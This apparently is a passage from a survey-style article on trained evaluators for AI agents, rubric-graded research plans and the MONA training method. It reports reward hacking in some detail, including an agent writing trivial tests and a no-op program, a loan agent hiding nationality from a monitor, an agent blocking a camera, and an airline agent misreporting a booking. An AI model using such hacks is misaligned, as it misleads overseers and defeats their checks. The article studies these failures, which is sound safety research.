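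Training a policy on many environments also avoids much of the damage. The 4.0-point lead over the best general-purpose agent claimed in the paper's abstract is based on the evaluator's best average, 63.3 with beam search. But the table in the final version includes a tuned agent, ATLAS, with an average of 64.9. ATLAS had trained on seven of the nine sets of tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do on unfamiliar ones.

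### Which agents benefit

The explicit evaluator learned from attempts by an 8B agent, but it also improved the scores of other agents. When it chose among five attempts, Llama 3 70B's score rose from 62.4 to 74.9 and a 1B model's rose from 16.3 to 19.2. Stronger agents seemed to gain more, whereas Chen and colleagues report larger gains for weaker agents.

These findings are compatible. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a perfect choice among five independent attempts improves the success rate by

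$$1 - (1-p)^5 - p.$$

This is 18 percentage points at $p = 0.05$, 53 points at $p = 0.33$, and 10 points at $p = 0.9$. It is smaller at the extremes because very weak agents rarely produce a good trajectory to choose, while very strong agents usually succeed without a choice. Whether a stronger agent benefits more therefore depends on how hard the tasks are for it.

The evaluator can also fail badly when applied to other agents. With Qwen2.5-14B, it raised the average score from 52.1 to 59.3, but lowered the score from 80.0 to 48.3 on questions that require looking things up with tools. The evaluator must have systematically chosen bad attempts on those questions.

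The evaluator seems to judge largely by whether the agent's actions resemble those of successful runs, which may explain some of its errors. When Xia and colleagues gave it only the actions, without the agent's reasoning or the environment's replies, it still raised the average to 58.3, compared with 61.5 for the full version. Judging by resemblance would be a poor way to catch the airline agent that reported a booking after the tool had returned an error.

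### Choosing among longer runs

Later studies applied trained evaluators to much longer tasks. In *TRACE* (2026), a small model chose among 16 long web-search runs per question, using the documents that different runs had in common. The chosen answers were right 78.6 percent of the time, averaged over three question sets and two agents. A majority vote over the same runs scored 3.1 percentage points lower. This comparison, which *ARMAP* lacks, shows a real but modest benefit from learning how to choose.

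Most of the other work concerns software engineering. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real software projects. An agent reads the code, edits it and runs commands, and hidden tests check whether the problem is solved. Evaluators are needed because everyday work lacks such tests. Researchers use the hidden tests to train and assess evaluators that must work without them.

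In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained an evaluator with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. It reads a complete run and answers YES or NO to whether the problem is solved. The run's score is the probability of YES relative to NO. Choosing among 32 runs, the evaluator raised the share of solved problems from 51.6 to 62.0 percent for the agent Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0 to 74.6 percent for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

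Older evaluators gained little or nothing from the same choice. With the one from SWE-Gym, an earlier project, the figures were 51.2 and 65.4 percent, so picking from 32 runs was worse than making one. Shum and colleagues identify two likely reasons:

- **Input length.** Older evaluators mostly accepted up to 32,000 tokens. Only 12.5 percent of the runs fit into that, while 99.5 percent fit into 128,000. Extending the limit from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens raised the stronger agent's result from 67.4 to 74.4 percent.
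- **Training data.** Evaluators with fewer than 5,000 training examples sometimes did worse as the number of runs to choose from grew. One failed run with a mistakenly high score is enough to spoil the choice. Results for selection improved up to about 25,000 examples.

These examples were real agents' attempts, which had passed or failed real tests. ARMAP's WebShop evaluator used a tenth as many pairs, and the failures in them were artificial, so its success on short tasks is little evidence of whether its method would work here.

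An evaluator that chooses well among runs can still give a poor training signal. Two early versions of the evaluator improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When the researchers used them as rewards to train an agent, one produced steady progress and the other made training collapse. Selection depends only on which run gets the top score, but training uses the scores of all the runs, and the evaluator that made training collapse gave many failed runs high scores.

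Another approach has the evaluator predict what the tests would report. In *SWE-World* (2026), a trained model writes several simulated test reports for each run, each with a pass or fail verdict, and the evaluator picks the run with the most passes. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses this model with three reports per run. The verdicts were right 77.6 percent of the time, and the share of solved problems rose with the number of runs, though it stayed below what a perfect choice would achieve.

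In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) reached a similar accuracy with an evaluator that also explains its verdicts. Training on 119,000 runs raised its accuracy from 57 to 78 percent, but an evaluator that accepted every run would have scored 66 percent, because two thirds of the test runs were successes. The trained evaluator recognised 64 percent of the failed runs, and 18 percent of the runs it accepted had failed. The main phase of training took 533 hours on 128 processors.

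### Evaluators outside the benchmark

Hidden tests measure only part of what users want from a programmer. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an evaluator on 38,000 conversations between users and coding agents. They measured success by "code survival", the share of an agent's lines that remained in the final version of the code. Only 4 percent of the pieces of work had a code survival score. For the rest, a language model marked 24 features of the agent's conduct and the user's response, such as "insufficient testing" or "user frustration". The evaluator learned to predict these features as well as code survival.

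Evaluators trained only on benchmark runs scored a successful piece of real work above an unsuccessful one just 45 to 48 percent of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Transfer worked better in the other direction. On SWE-bench tasks where the choice of run could make a difference, the evaluator trained on real work beat a random pick from eight runs by 15.9 points. The poor transfer from benchmarks to real work limits how far the encouraging result from *AgentRM* applies, because all of its tasks, familiar or not, were benchmarks with a clear score at the end.

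### Whether training is worth it

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, argue that trained reward models often fail outside their own field and that a prompted model will do if one reads its scores more carefully. Ordinary judges give a whole number, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, this led to ties in 27 percent of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues use the probabilities that the model gives to each of 20 possible scores and compute the average,

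$$R(x,h) = \sum_{g=1}^{20} p(v_g \mid x, h)\,\phi(v_g),$$

where $\phi(v_g)$ is the numerical value of score $v_g$. A judge that wavers between 14 and 15 thus gives something in between. They also average over repeated readings and over several criteria. With all 20 score levels instead of one, the judge picked the successful run of a pair in 77.5 percent of cases, up from 73.1, and combining three criteria brought this to 78.3 percent. Using the method to choose among runs solved 86.5 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench's second version. Across all the runs on the public leaderboard, at least one had succeeded for 98.9 percent of the tasks, so better choices could still add a lot.

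The same method did less well in *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), which also measured cost. Each agent's own model served as the judge. The paper compared this method with a 4B evaluator that scores each action the agent proposes during the run. When the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and takes the highest-scoring one. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved and the cost relative to a single run.

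| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Prompted evaluator chooses among three runs | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Perfect choice among three runs | 82.2% | 3.00 | 80.6% | 3.00 |
| 4B evaluator at doubtful steps, untrained | 76.9% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 1.17 |
| 4B evaluator at doubtful steps, trained | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

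For MiniMax, choosing among finished runs captured about 6 percent of the possible gain and cost three and a half times as much. The step evaluator did slightly better for 9 percent more, because the agent proposed alternatives at fewer than 4 percent of its steps. (The costs leave out the small evaluator itself, which the researchers ran on their own machines.)

Training added little accuracy in this case. The untrained 4B model already achieved most of the improvement for MiniMax, and the remaining 0.3 points are well within the variation between repeated tests. Training mainly reduced how often the evaluator intervened, from 12.6 to 3.4 percent of steps. Zou and colleagues did not test a trained evaluator of finished runs, so their results don't contradict the larger gains of *SWE-RM*. But those gains came from agents that failed more often, and each required 32 complete runs.

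## The case for grading plans before they are carried out

The evaluators described so far score actions that an agent has already taken. That works when a failed attempt has minor consequences, as in a simulated shop, but a badly designed medical trial can harm patients, and a long research project may produce no outcome reward for a year. Supervisors of research students read and criticise a proposal before anyone runs an experiment. They can spot a missing control group or a budget overrun in the minutes it takes to read the plan.

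Goel and colleagues train a model on this kind of criticism. They argue that no medical simulator is good enough to replace real trials, and that letting a model learn medicine by trial and error would waste resources and raise ethical problems, especially early in training, when its plans are still bad.

### Rubrics from published papers

Research plans have no answer key, so the researchers make one from published papers. A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, reads each paper and picks out up to three insights. For each insight, it writes a research goal (the problem the scientists faced before they had the insight), 15 possible rubric items and a reference solution. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, cuts the 15 items to ten and keeps the best goal from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning, and the researchers built similar sets from medical papers and recent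 preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

The planner is Qwen3-30B, an open model, and it receives only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model grades the plans using the rubric and the reference solution. This extra information makes grading easier than planning, even though the planner and grader start out identical. For example, a model that would never have included a certain control experiment in its own plan can still check whether a plan contains one if the rubric lists it.

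The idea of giving extra information only to the grader comes from Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders should cheat*. They asked models to pick the better of two answers in RewardBench, a test for evaluators. Written grading guidelines raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 82.1 to 88.0 percent and that of the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro from 88.1 to 94.4 percent, so Flash with guidelines performed about as well as Pro without them. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because a model had derived some of the guidelines from rated answers in the same test.

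The information did not remove every bias. In a test with questions about images, Zhou and colleagues calculated what share of the grader's errors a given bias could explain. With the information, the share fell from 73 to 64 percent for a preference for long answers, but stayed about the same for a preference for the grader's own answers (43 percent without the information, 46 percent with it). The second preference is a concern when a model grades a copy of itself. A simple preference for its own writing would mostly cancel out, because training compares plans by the same planner with one another, but a blind spot shared by planner and grader would not.

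### From rubric to reward

For each of the ten items, the grader looks at the relevant part of the plan and checks seven general guidelines. That part must cover everything the item asks for, give specific details, contain no overlooked flaw, justify its choices, avoid needless cost, raise no ethical problem and fit the rest of the plan. An item counts only if the grader finds no violation at all. The reward is

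$$r = \frac{\text{items satisfied}}{\text{items in the rubric}} - \text{format penalty},$$

where the penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required tags, and 0 otherwise. Goel and colleagues introduced the limit because plans grew much longer in early training runs. A longer plan is more likely to touch on each item, and model judges tend to favour length anyway. The planner may still reason for as long as it likes before it writes the plan.

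The training method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The planner writes eight plans for the same goal, and the algorithm raises the probability of plans that score above the group's average reward and lowers the probability of the others.

One test goal is to design a system that automatically improves the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. The table shows how many of the seven guidelines Claude Sonnet 4 found violated for each item. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of three models that graded the test plans.

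| Rubric item, shortened | Original model's plan | Tuned model's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no manual work | 0 | 0 |
| Updates repeatedly, using feedback from tool use | 0 | 0 |
| Corrects inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate text | 0 | 0 |
| Handles many tools without much extra cost | 4 | 2 |
| Keeps up when tools change | 0 | 0 |
| Learns by trial and error | 4 | 0 |
| Explores a diverse range of uses | 4 | 2 |
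| Stops when successive versions hardly differ | 4 | 1 |
| Handles complex parameters and errors | 3 | 0 |
| Works for different language models | 4 | 3 |
| **Items satisfied** | **4 of 10** | **6 of 10** |

The original plan relies only on observing how models happen to use the tools. The tuned plan adds a small model that tries the tools out and records what happens, so it gets credit for the item on trial and error. Its stopping rule violates only one guideline, but under the strict rule it gets no more credit than if it had violated four.

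GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the original plan 2 out of 10 and the tuned plan 5 out of 10. The original plan is described as needing no human annotation, but it relies on a classifier trained on human-annotated edits. Both models flagged this problem, which Claude had missed.

The example also shows two weaknesses of the rubric. Its first five items repeat requirements already stated in the goal, and they include all four items that Claude credited to the original plan. Some later items are too specific. One requires stopping when successive versions hardly differ, apparently because the published system used that rule, so a planner with a different but equally sensible rule would lose the point.

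### What the experts preferred

To find out whether higher scores mean better plans, Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners. Three experts compared the original and tuned models' plans for each of 100 goals. At 45 minutes per comparison, this adds up to the study's 225 hours. (An annotator in the pilot had used a language model, so the researchers hid instructions in white text in the guidelines to expose anyone who pasted them into one.)

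The experts preferred the tuned model's plan in 70 percent of the comparisons (70 percent of goals, in the wording of the paper's abstract). The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 8 means a graduate student could mostly follow the plan with some further help. The experts rated 84 percent of the rubric items as at least likely to be necessary for a good plan.

When all three experts agreed, they chose the tuned plan 31 times and the original twice. If each expert independently had a 70 percent chance of preferring the tuned plan, there would be about 34 unanimous verdicts for it and three against. The experts therefore agreed about as often as their overall preference alone would produce, so the unanimous verdicts add little evidence beyond that preference.

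The tuned plans did best on meeting the stated requirements, where they won 77 percent of comparisons, and on the outcomes the experts predicted, where they won 73 percent. But they won only 44 percent on clarity and 36 percent on feasibility, because they had become more complicated. The 750-word limit keeps plans short, but a planner can still pack in more components. For example, the tuned plan for tool documentation includes a separate agent for every tool, a knowledge graph and live tests on 5 percent of the traffic, and all three model graders objected to its cost.

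This seems to be the kind of blind spot that a planner and its copy share. During training, Qwen's grades for cost efficiency rose while Claude's fell. After about 120 training steps, Claude's overall scores also stopped following Qwen's, and the plans began to include more and more unnecessary details. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100. They could do this because they had a stronger model to check the grader, but a developer training the strongest model would need human experts instead.

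Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the study measures what experts expect of a plan, not whether the plans they prefer lead to better research.

### Gains that only models have judged

For medicine and the preprints, the evidence comes from models alone. Three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) graded the test plans with the rubrics. The paper reports relative gains of 12 to 22 percent, which correspond to three to six percentage points:

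| Test goals | Items satisfied, original model | Items satisfied, model tuned on the same field |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 25.6% | 31.4% |
| Preprints | 27.3% | 30.6% |
| Medicine | 39.6% | 45.0% |

The model graders were much stricter than the experts, who found that the original machine-learning plans satisfied 73.8 percent of the items and the tuned plans satisfied 79.8 percent. Both found a gain of about six percentage points, which is some reassurance that the models' grades correctly show which set of plans is better.

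The case is weaker outside machine learning. The same three models compared plans side by side, using instructions similar to the experts'. GPT-5 and Gemini preferred the tuned plans for both preprints and medicine, but Claude preferred them only 29 percent of the time for preprints and 28 percent for medicine, although it had given them higher rubric scores. A plan can apparently satisfy more rubric items and still look worse as a whole. On the machine-learning goals, the three models' majority verdict matched the experts' majority 69 percent of the time, with a kappa of only 0.30.

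The model tuned on medical papers also scored higher on the preprints (32.1 percent) than the model tuned on preprints. Goel and colleagues conclude that training teaches what makes research plans good in general. It may also teach models to include features that model graders tend to score highly, such as specific detail, and these scores can't separate the two effects.

Another result suggests that the score depends heavily on how fully a plan is written out, and less on whether its central idea is good. Claude graded the reference solutions, which summarise what the published papers from leading conferences did, and found only 24.1 percent of the items satisfied. A tuned model with 4 billion parameters reached 29.7 percent on the same goals. The researchers explain that the summaries were vague and left out important details and reasons. The model's higher score therefore does not mean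 that it planned better research than the papers did.

Even so, learning from rubric scores worked far better than imitation. When the researchers trained the same small model to reproduce the reference solutions, its score fell from 12.0 to 3.4 percent, because it copied the solutions' style and began to ignore explicit requirements. Both parts of the grading scheme helped. The small model reached 20.9 percent without the goal-specific rubrics and 19.8 percent without the general guidelines.

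### Keeping the answer out of the question

If a rubric item only repeats the goal, a planner can satisfy it by paraphrasing the goal. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11.9 to 34.1 percent of the criteria in existing datasets could be inferred from the question alone. It therefore takes the question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer, which anchors the criteria, from the paper's method and experiments. This reduced the share of inferable criteria to 3.7 percent across 20,000 papers in computer science, physics and economics.

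They also use each rubric twice. In the first stage, the model writes a plan without seeing the rubric, while a copy that can see it calculates its own probabilities for each next word. Training moves the first model's probabilities towards the copy's. This gives feedback on every word, whereas GRPO gives a single score for the whole plan. The second stage is GRPO with rubric scores. Together, the two stages raised the average score on five sets of research questions by 4.8 to 5.6 points for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, more than either stage alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash both generated PaperGym's criteria and scored the answers, so these gains too depend on a model's judgement.

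The drawback of separating question from answer is that the less a question reveals about the published method, the more its criteria may reward a planner for guessing the choices the authors happened to make. GPT-5.1 scored 61.7 out of 100 on Goel and colleagues' machine-learning goals but only 36.6 and 34.1 on PaperGym's two tests. Some of that gap may exist because paraphrasing the question no longer earns a high score, and some because good plans lose points when they differ from the paper.

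### Citations as a score

A rubric tests only whether a plan is a sound way to reach a given goal. Goel and colleagues leave the human researcher to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, try to learn that judgement from citation records. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The two papers in each pair come from the same field and period, and one has significantly more citations. Their evaluator reads both titles and abstracts and predicts which paper has more citations.

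A prediction counts as correct only if it stays the same when the papers are swapped, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7 to 82.7 percent, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6. The trained evaluator did as well on papers from 2025, which appeared after the training papers. It also predicted which of two conference submissions had received better reviews, with 88.5 percent accuracy, although it had learned only from citations. When the researchers matched pairs by author and institution, or by topic, training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the evaluator has learned more than which authors, institutions and topics are popular.

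Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the evaluator to train a 30-billion-parameter model to propose follow-up ideas to well-known papers. Several ideas for the same paper compete in a round-robin tournament, and each idea's reward is its share of wins. An idea that beats six of seven rivals gets $6/7 \approx 0.86$. Three other language models, acting as judges, preferred the tuned model's ideas to the original model's in 81.5 percent of cases. The figure was 73.0 percent when the evaluator used in training had never learned from citations, so the citation records added 8.5 points.

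This score measures how attractive other scientists are likely to find an abstract. It doesn't measure whether the experiment would work, and nobody tested any of the ideas. The evaluator also learned from abstracts of finished papers, which can include actual results. An abstract for a proposed study can include only promised results, so a model trained with this score might learn to promise more.

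### Plans that a program can check

In some fields, plans are formal enough for a program to check, but the program needs a formal statement of what the user wants. *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance* (Burns, Hughes and Sycara, 2024) describes PlanCritic, a system for this problem. Its test scenario is a blocked waterway, where ships have to clear debris and move a wreck. A user reads a draft plan and comments in plain English, for example that no underwater debris should be removed. GPT-4 translates the comment into a formal constraint, and a conventional planning program finds a plan that obeys it. If GPT-4 mistranslates the comment, the plan will obey the wrong constraint.

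PlanCritic therefore makes 20 altered versions of the translation and has the planning program produce a plan for each. A small neural network estimates whether each plan complies with the user's original comment. PlanCritic keeps the best half of the versions and uses them to produce new ones, for up to three generations.

The network's score measures how well a plan obeys the comment. Its 22,250 training examples contain no human votes, so the score does not measure how much people like the plan. The researchers started from formal constraints, used the planning and checking programs to find plans that obeyed or broke them, and had a language model turn the constraints into English. The network was right on 75 percent of the examples held back from training.

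Across 277 comments, adding the search to GPT-4's translation raised the share of plans that did what the user had asked from 32.5 percent to 47.7 percent. The search repaired 76 plans but spoiled 34 of the 90 that had been right. For the request that all ships end at the dock, correct plans fell from 28 of 30 to 3. One reason is probably that the search starts from altered versions of the translation, so it can lose a correct one. It also stops as soon as a plan gets a perfect score, and with only one comment to satisfy, one mistaken approval is enough to end it. An evaluator that always chose correctly between the old plan and the new one would have reached 60 percent.

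### Scoring a trip day by day

Travel plans combine hard limits, such as a budget, with matters of taste. Zhou, Hong and colleagues, in *Constrained Human Preference Alignment for Natural Language Planning with LLMs*, score an itinerary in steps, such as its separate days, with a process reward model trained on preferences. The sum,

$$R(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{D} r_t(x),$$

is the fitness of plan $x$ in an evolutionary search, where $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $D$ is the number of steps. A language model writes a first set of plans, rewrites the parts that score poorly or break a constraint, and sometimes merges good parts of two plans.

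Each $r_t$ is meant to measure how well one part of the trip suits the traveller. The sum of these scores can miss problems with the trip as a whole. For example, five hotels can each look reasonable but together exceed the budget, so the method needs its separate penalties for broken constraints.

On TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning tasks with budgets and other requirements, the method succeeded in 84.3 percent of cases, compared with 55.3 percent for Best-of-N and 80.5 percent for repeatedly revising a plan. Its lead was larger on two other sets of planning tasks. The paper doesn't include the number of plans each method could try, so the method may have led partly because it tried more plans.

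The success rates show that the plans met the stated constraints, but the evidence that they matched people's preferences is weaker. "Human preference alignment" rose by about three to four points over a single attempt, but the figures come from three reward models, and no traveller rated the trips. The paper also doesn't explain whose preferences the step scores are based on. The preference results therefore show only that one set of reward models gave higher scores to plans selected by another set.

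## The case for rewarding approval instead of outcomes

Goel and colleagues' planner receives its score before anyone acts on the plan, so it can't raise the score by influencing what happens afterwards. An agent that acts can influence its score this way. When training rewards it for how a task turns out, it learns whatever sequence of actions tends to end in a high score, including sequences that work by corrupting the score. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to remove this incentive even when nobody can recognise the corruption.

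The case for rewarding approval draws on a game of Go. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. The move could be good without anyone understanding it, because the rules of Go define exactly what winning is. A score for office work or research only approximates what people want. If an agent gets a high score on such work with a strategy that nobody understands, it may have found a brilliant solution or an error in the score, and the overseer (the person or system that supplies the scores) may be unable to tell which.

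Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward when they notice bad behaviour, so hacking that nobody notices goes uncorrected. Training an agent against an imperfect monitor can make things worse, because it selects for behaviour that the monitor misses. Better evaluators help, but Farquhar and colleagues expect AI systems to become too capable for people to judge. They propose letting the agent learn only those long-term strategies whose point the overseer can see in advance.

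MONA targets "multi-step reward hacking", in which an undesired strategy gets a high total score and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that score but not sufficient alone. Ordinary step scores don't prevent this, because training normally credits each action with later scores as well as its own.

### Approval-directed agents

Farquhar and colleagues trace their aim to the approval-directed agents that Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a particular person would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate, rather than pursuing a goal. *Abstract approval-direction*, a later post about the same design, describes this as picking the action $a$ that maximises $V(a)$, a measure of how good the operator would judge the action to be on reflection.

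An approval-directed chess player makes the moves that its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best. It makes a move only if both it and the overseer think the move is good, so the weaker judge of the two limits how well it plays. But design mistakes should do less harm. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide this from anyone who might correct it. If a tired overseer rates actions carelessly, an approval-directed agent will act carelessly, but it has no reason to hide the problem unless the overseer would approve of hiding it.

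### From outcomes to approval

MONA turns this idea into a training method. Let $r(s_n, a)$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s_n$. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that chooses

$$\arg\max_a \Big( r(s_n, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=n+1}^{N} \gamma^{\,j-n}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big] \Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The sum credits the action with everything that follows it. Myopic optimisation drops the sum:

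$$\arg\max_a \; r(s_n, a).$$

By itself this would be useless for most long tasks. The first search query in a shop earns nothing when the agent types it, so the agent would never learn to search. MONA therefore adds the overseer's approval:

$$\arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_n, a) + r^A(s_n, a) \big).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

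Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It can score up to 0.1 for the tests and up to 1 for the share of them that the program passes. If it writes thorough tests and its program passes 70 percent of them, it gets 0.8. If it writes trivial tests and its program passes them all, it gets 1.1. Ordinary training (without discounting) therefore favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the first step earns 0.1 either way, so training favours neither kind of test unless the overseer gives more approval to thorough ones.

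Theorem 3.1 in the paper describes the difference using control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could get a higher reward by controlling it directly. In a diagram of causes and effects, a chain of arrows then leads from the agent's action through that thing to a reward that counts for the action. Ordinary training creates such chains through every later state and reward, while MONA limits them to the immediate result of the action, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof only requires tracing the arrows, since later rewards don't count for the action under MONA.

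The theorem does not remove the agent's incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad action look good to a human rater. It also covers only what training rewards, and a trained model may act for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model with a "character" that leads it to pursue hacks its training never encouraged.

MONA doesn't have to limit an agent to copying its overseer. Suppose $r^A$ is the reward an expert could expect to collect by taking over after the action. Then $r^I + r^A$ is the expert's $Q$, the total expected from taking that action and leaving the rest to the expert. By a standard theorem of reinforcement learning, an agent that always takes the action with the highest $Q$ does at least as well as the expert. The theorem assumes exact values, but real overseers only have estimates.

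### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash agent wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. Both training methods used the same scores. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to behave like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

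After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training had learned to cheat. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote a program that returned the list unchanged and ten copies of one test, which used a list already in order. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training gave higher scores on the agents' own tests, but MONA gave better programs, as measured by separate tests that the agents never received. Since the scores ignored test coverage, they can't have taught the MONA agent to write varied tests. It probably had that habit before training and kept it, while ordinary training removed it.

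In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. By design, the "correct" decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70 percent of cases and nationality in all of them. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

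The MONA agent reached roughly that score, and the agent with ordinary training exceeded it, although the monitor found almost nothing in either agent's summaries. To check whether nationality caused the decisions, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and left everything else the same, including the decision that counted as correct. The MONA agent's score hardly changed, but the score of the agent with ordinary training fell sharply, so that agent's summaries must have carried information about nationality that the monitor missed.

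A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor's penalty did not teach the agent to hide its use of nationality. The researchers reversed the sign of the penalty and so rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still used nationality without mentioning it. They think the model tended to avoid the subject even before training. The experiment shows that a monitor can miss such behaviour, but it is weak evidence that training against a monitor produces it.

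The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. Since an attempt lasts at most 50 steps, the second box always adds more than the extra steps subtract.

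This environment was simple enough for the researchers to vary how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from one step (MONA) to the whole attempt (ordinary training). They computed approval from how valuable each situation is to a policy that pushes in a single box, then added random noise to imitate a less competent overseer. Longer horizons led to more cheating. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating. Without any approval, agents with short horizons failed at the task but cheated less than agents with very noisy approval.

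The researchers also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the training removed the habit. This suggests that MONA changes the agent's incentives rather than only keeping it from discovering the trick.

All three environments in the MONA paper contain a hack worth finding by design, so the results can't show how often ordinary training produces multi-step hacks elsewhere. Ordinary training didn't produce one in another environment, covered only in an appendix, where two agents competed in a series of auctions. The agents could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. They tried several ways of colluding, but under ordinary training they ended up bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA.

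### Why approval can't wait for the result

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on what actually happens after the action. This requirement excludes most of the step scores that researchers compute automatically, including those of AgentPRM and PRInTS, both of which learn from outcomes.

In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval does depend on results. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen model, which training didn't change, made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the agent's approval. Although the agent couldn't coordinate with its future self, it soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to take nationality into account. The frozen model's reactions were predictable and the approval measured their result, so a summary could score well by producing the effect the designers wanted to exclude.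 A human rater judging the summary on its merits would have had no reason to reward it.

Because this trick worked, the researchers tested whether the original loan hack needed two coordinated steps. They gave the summaries from ordinary training to a frozen model and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in training, the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent, so the summary alone accounted for most of the agent's performance. Later, the agent did much better than the frozen model, which means it had learned to write and read its summaries in a coordinated way.

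Approval can come from many sources. The table lists the paper's options from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | The overseer must be able to plan the whole task |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer must see why the action helps |
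| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task personally and looks at the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator pays off |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real | This is ordinary training |

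Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than making and executing one. The overseer can take as long as necessary and could even commission a research project before approving an action.

### What MONA gives up

MONA does not protect against hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Flattery is another example, since one pleasing but false reply can earn a high rating immediately. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make steps small enough that the overseer can judge them accurately and no single step can do unacceptable harm, but nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

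The other drawback is weaker performance. A MONA agent is unlikely to learn a move like AlphaGo's, because an overseer who mistakes the move for a blunder won't approve of it. The need for approval excludes brilliant strategies as well as harmful ones. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, except where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable. They thought better monitoring should come first.

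A compromise is to let the agent optimise over the next few steps and use approval for everything after them. This usually improves performance and leaves more room for hacks, but there are exceptions. The paper constructs a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. Myopia removes the reward for setting up a hack, but a myopic agent can still take the first step of one if that step happens to earn an immediate reward.

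### Learning the approval

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a known correct policy, which real overseers don't have. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to learn it from examples. He began with the results that Farquhar and colleagues had published along with their code, without repeating the training:

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
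| Ordinary (original results) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval (original results) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

For the learned approval, Heath trained one classifier to predict whether an action belongs to an intended attempt and another to predict whether it belongs to a hacked one. The approval is the difference between the two probabilities.

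The absence of cheating in the last row means little, because the agent rarely achieved anything. It trained for 1,536 steps, enough for about 30 full-length attempts, compared with roughly a million steps in the original experiment. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, and longer training might improve its performance or bring the cheating back. He also ran most settings only once. The classifiers are limited too, because they learn from attempts that someone has already identified as hacked, while MONA's main attraction is that it should work when the overseer can't identify such attempts.

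### An agent that looks for the evaluator's mistakes

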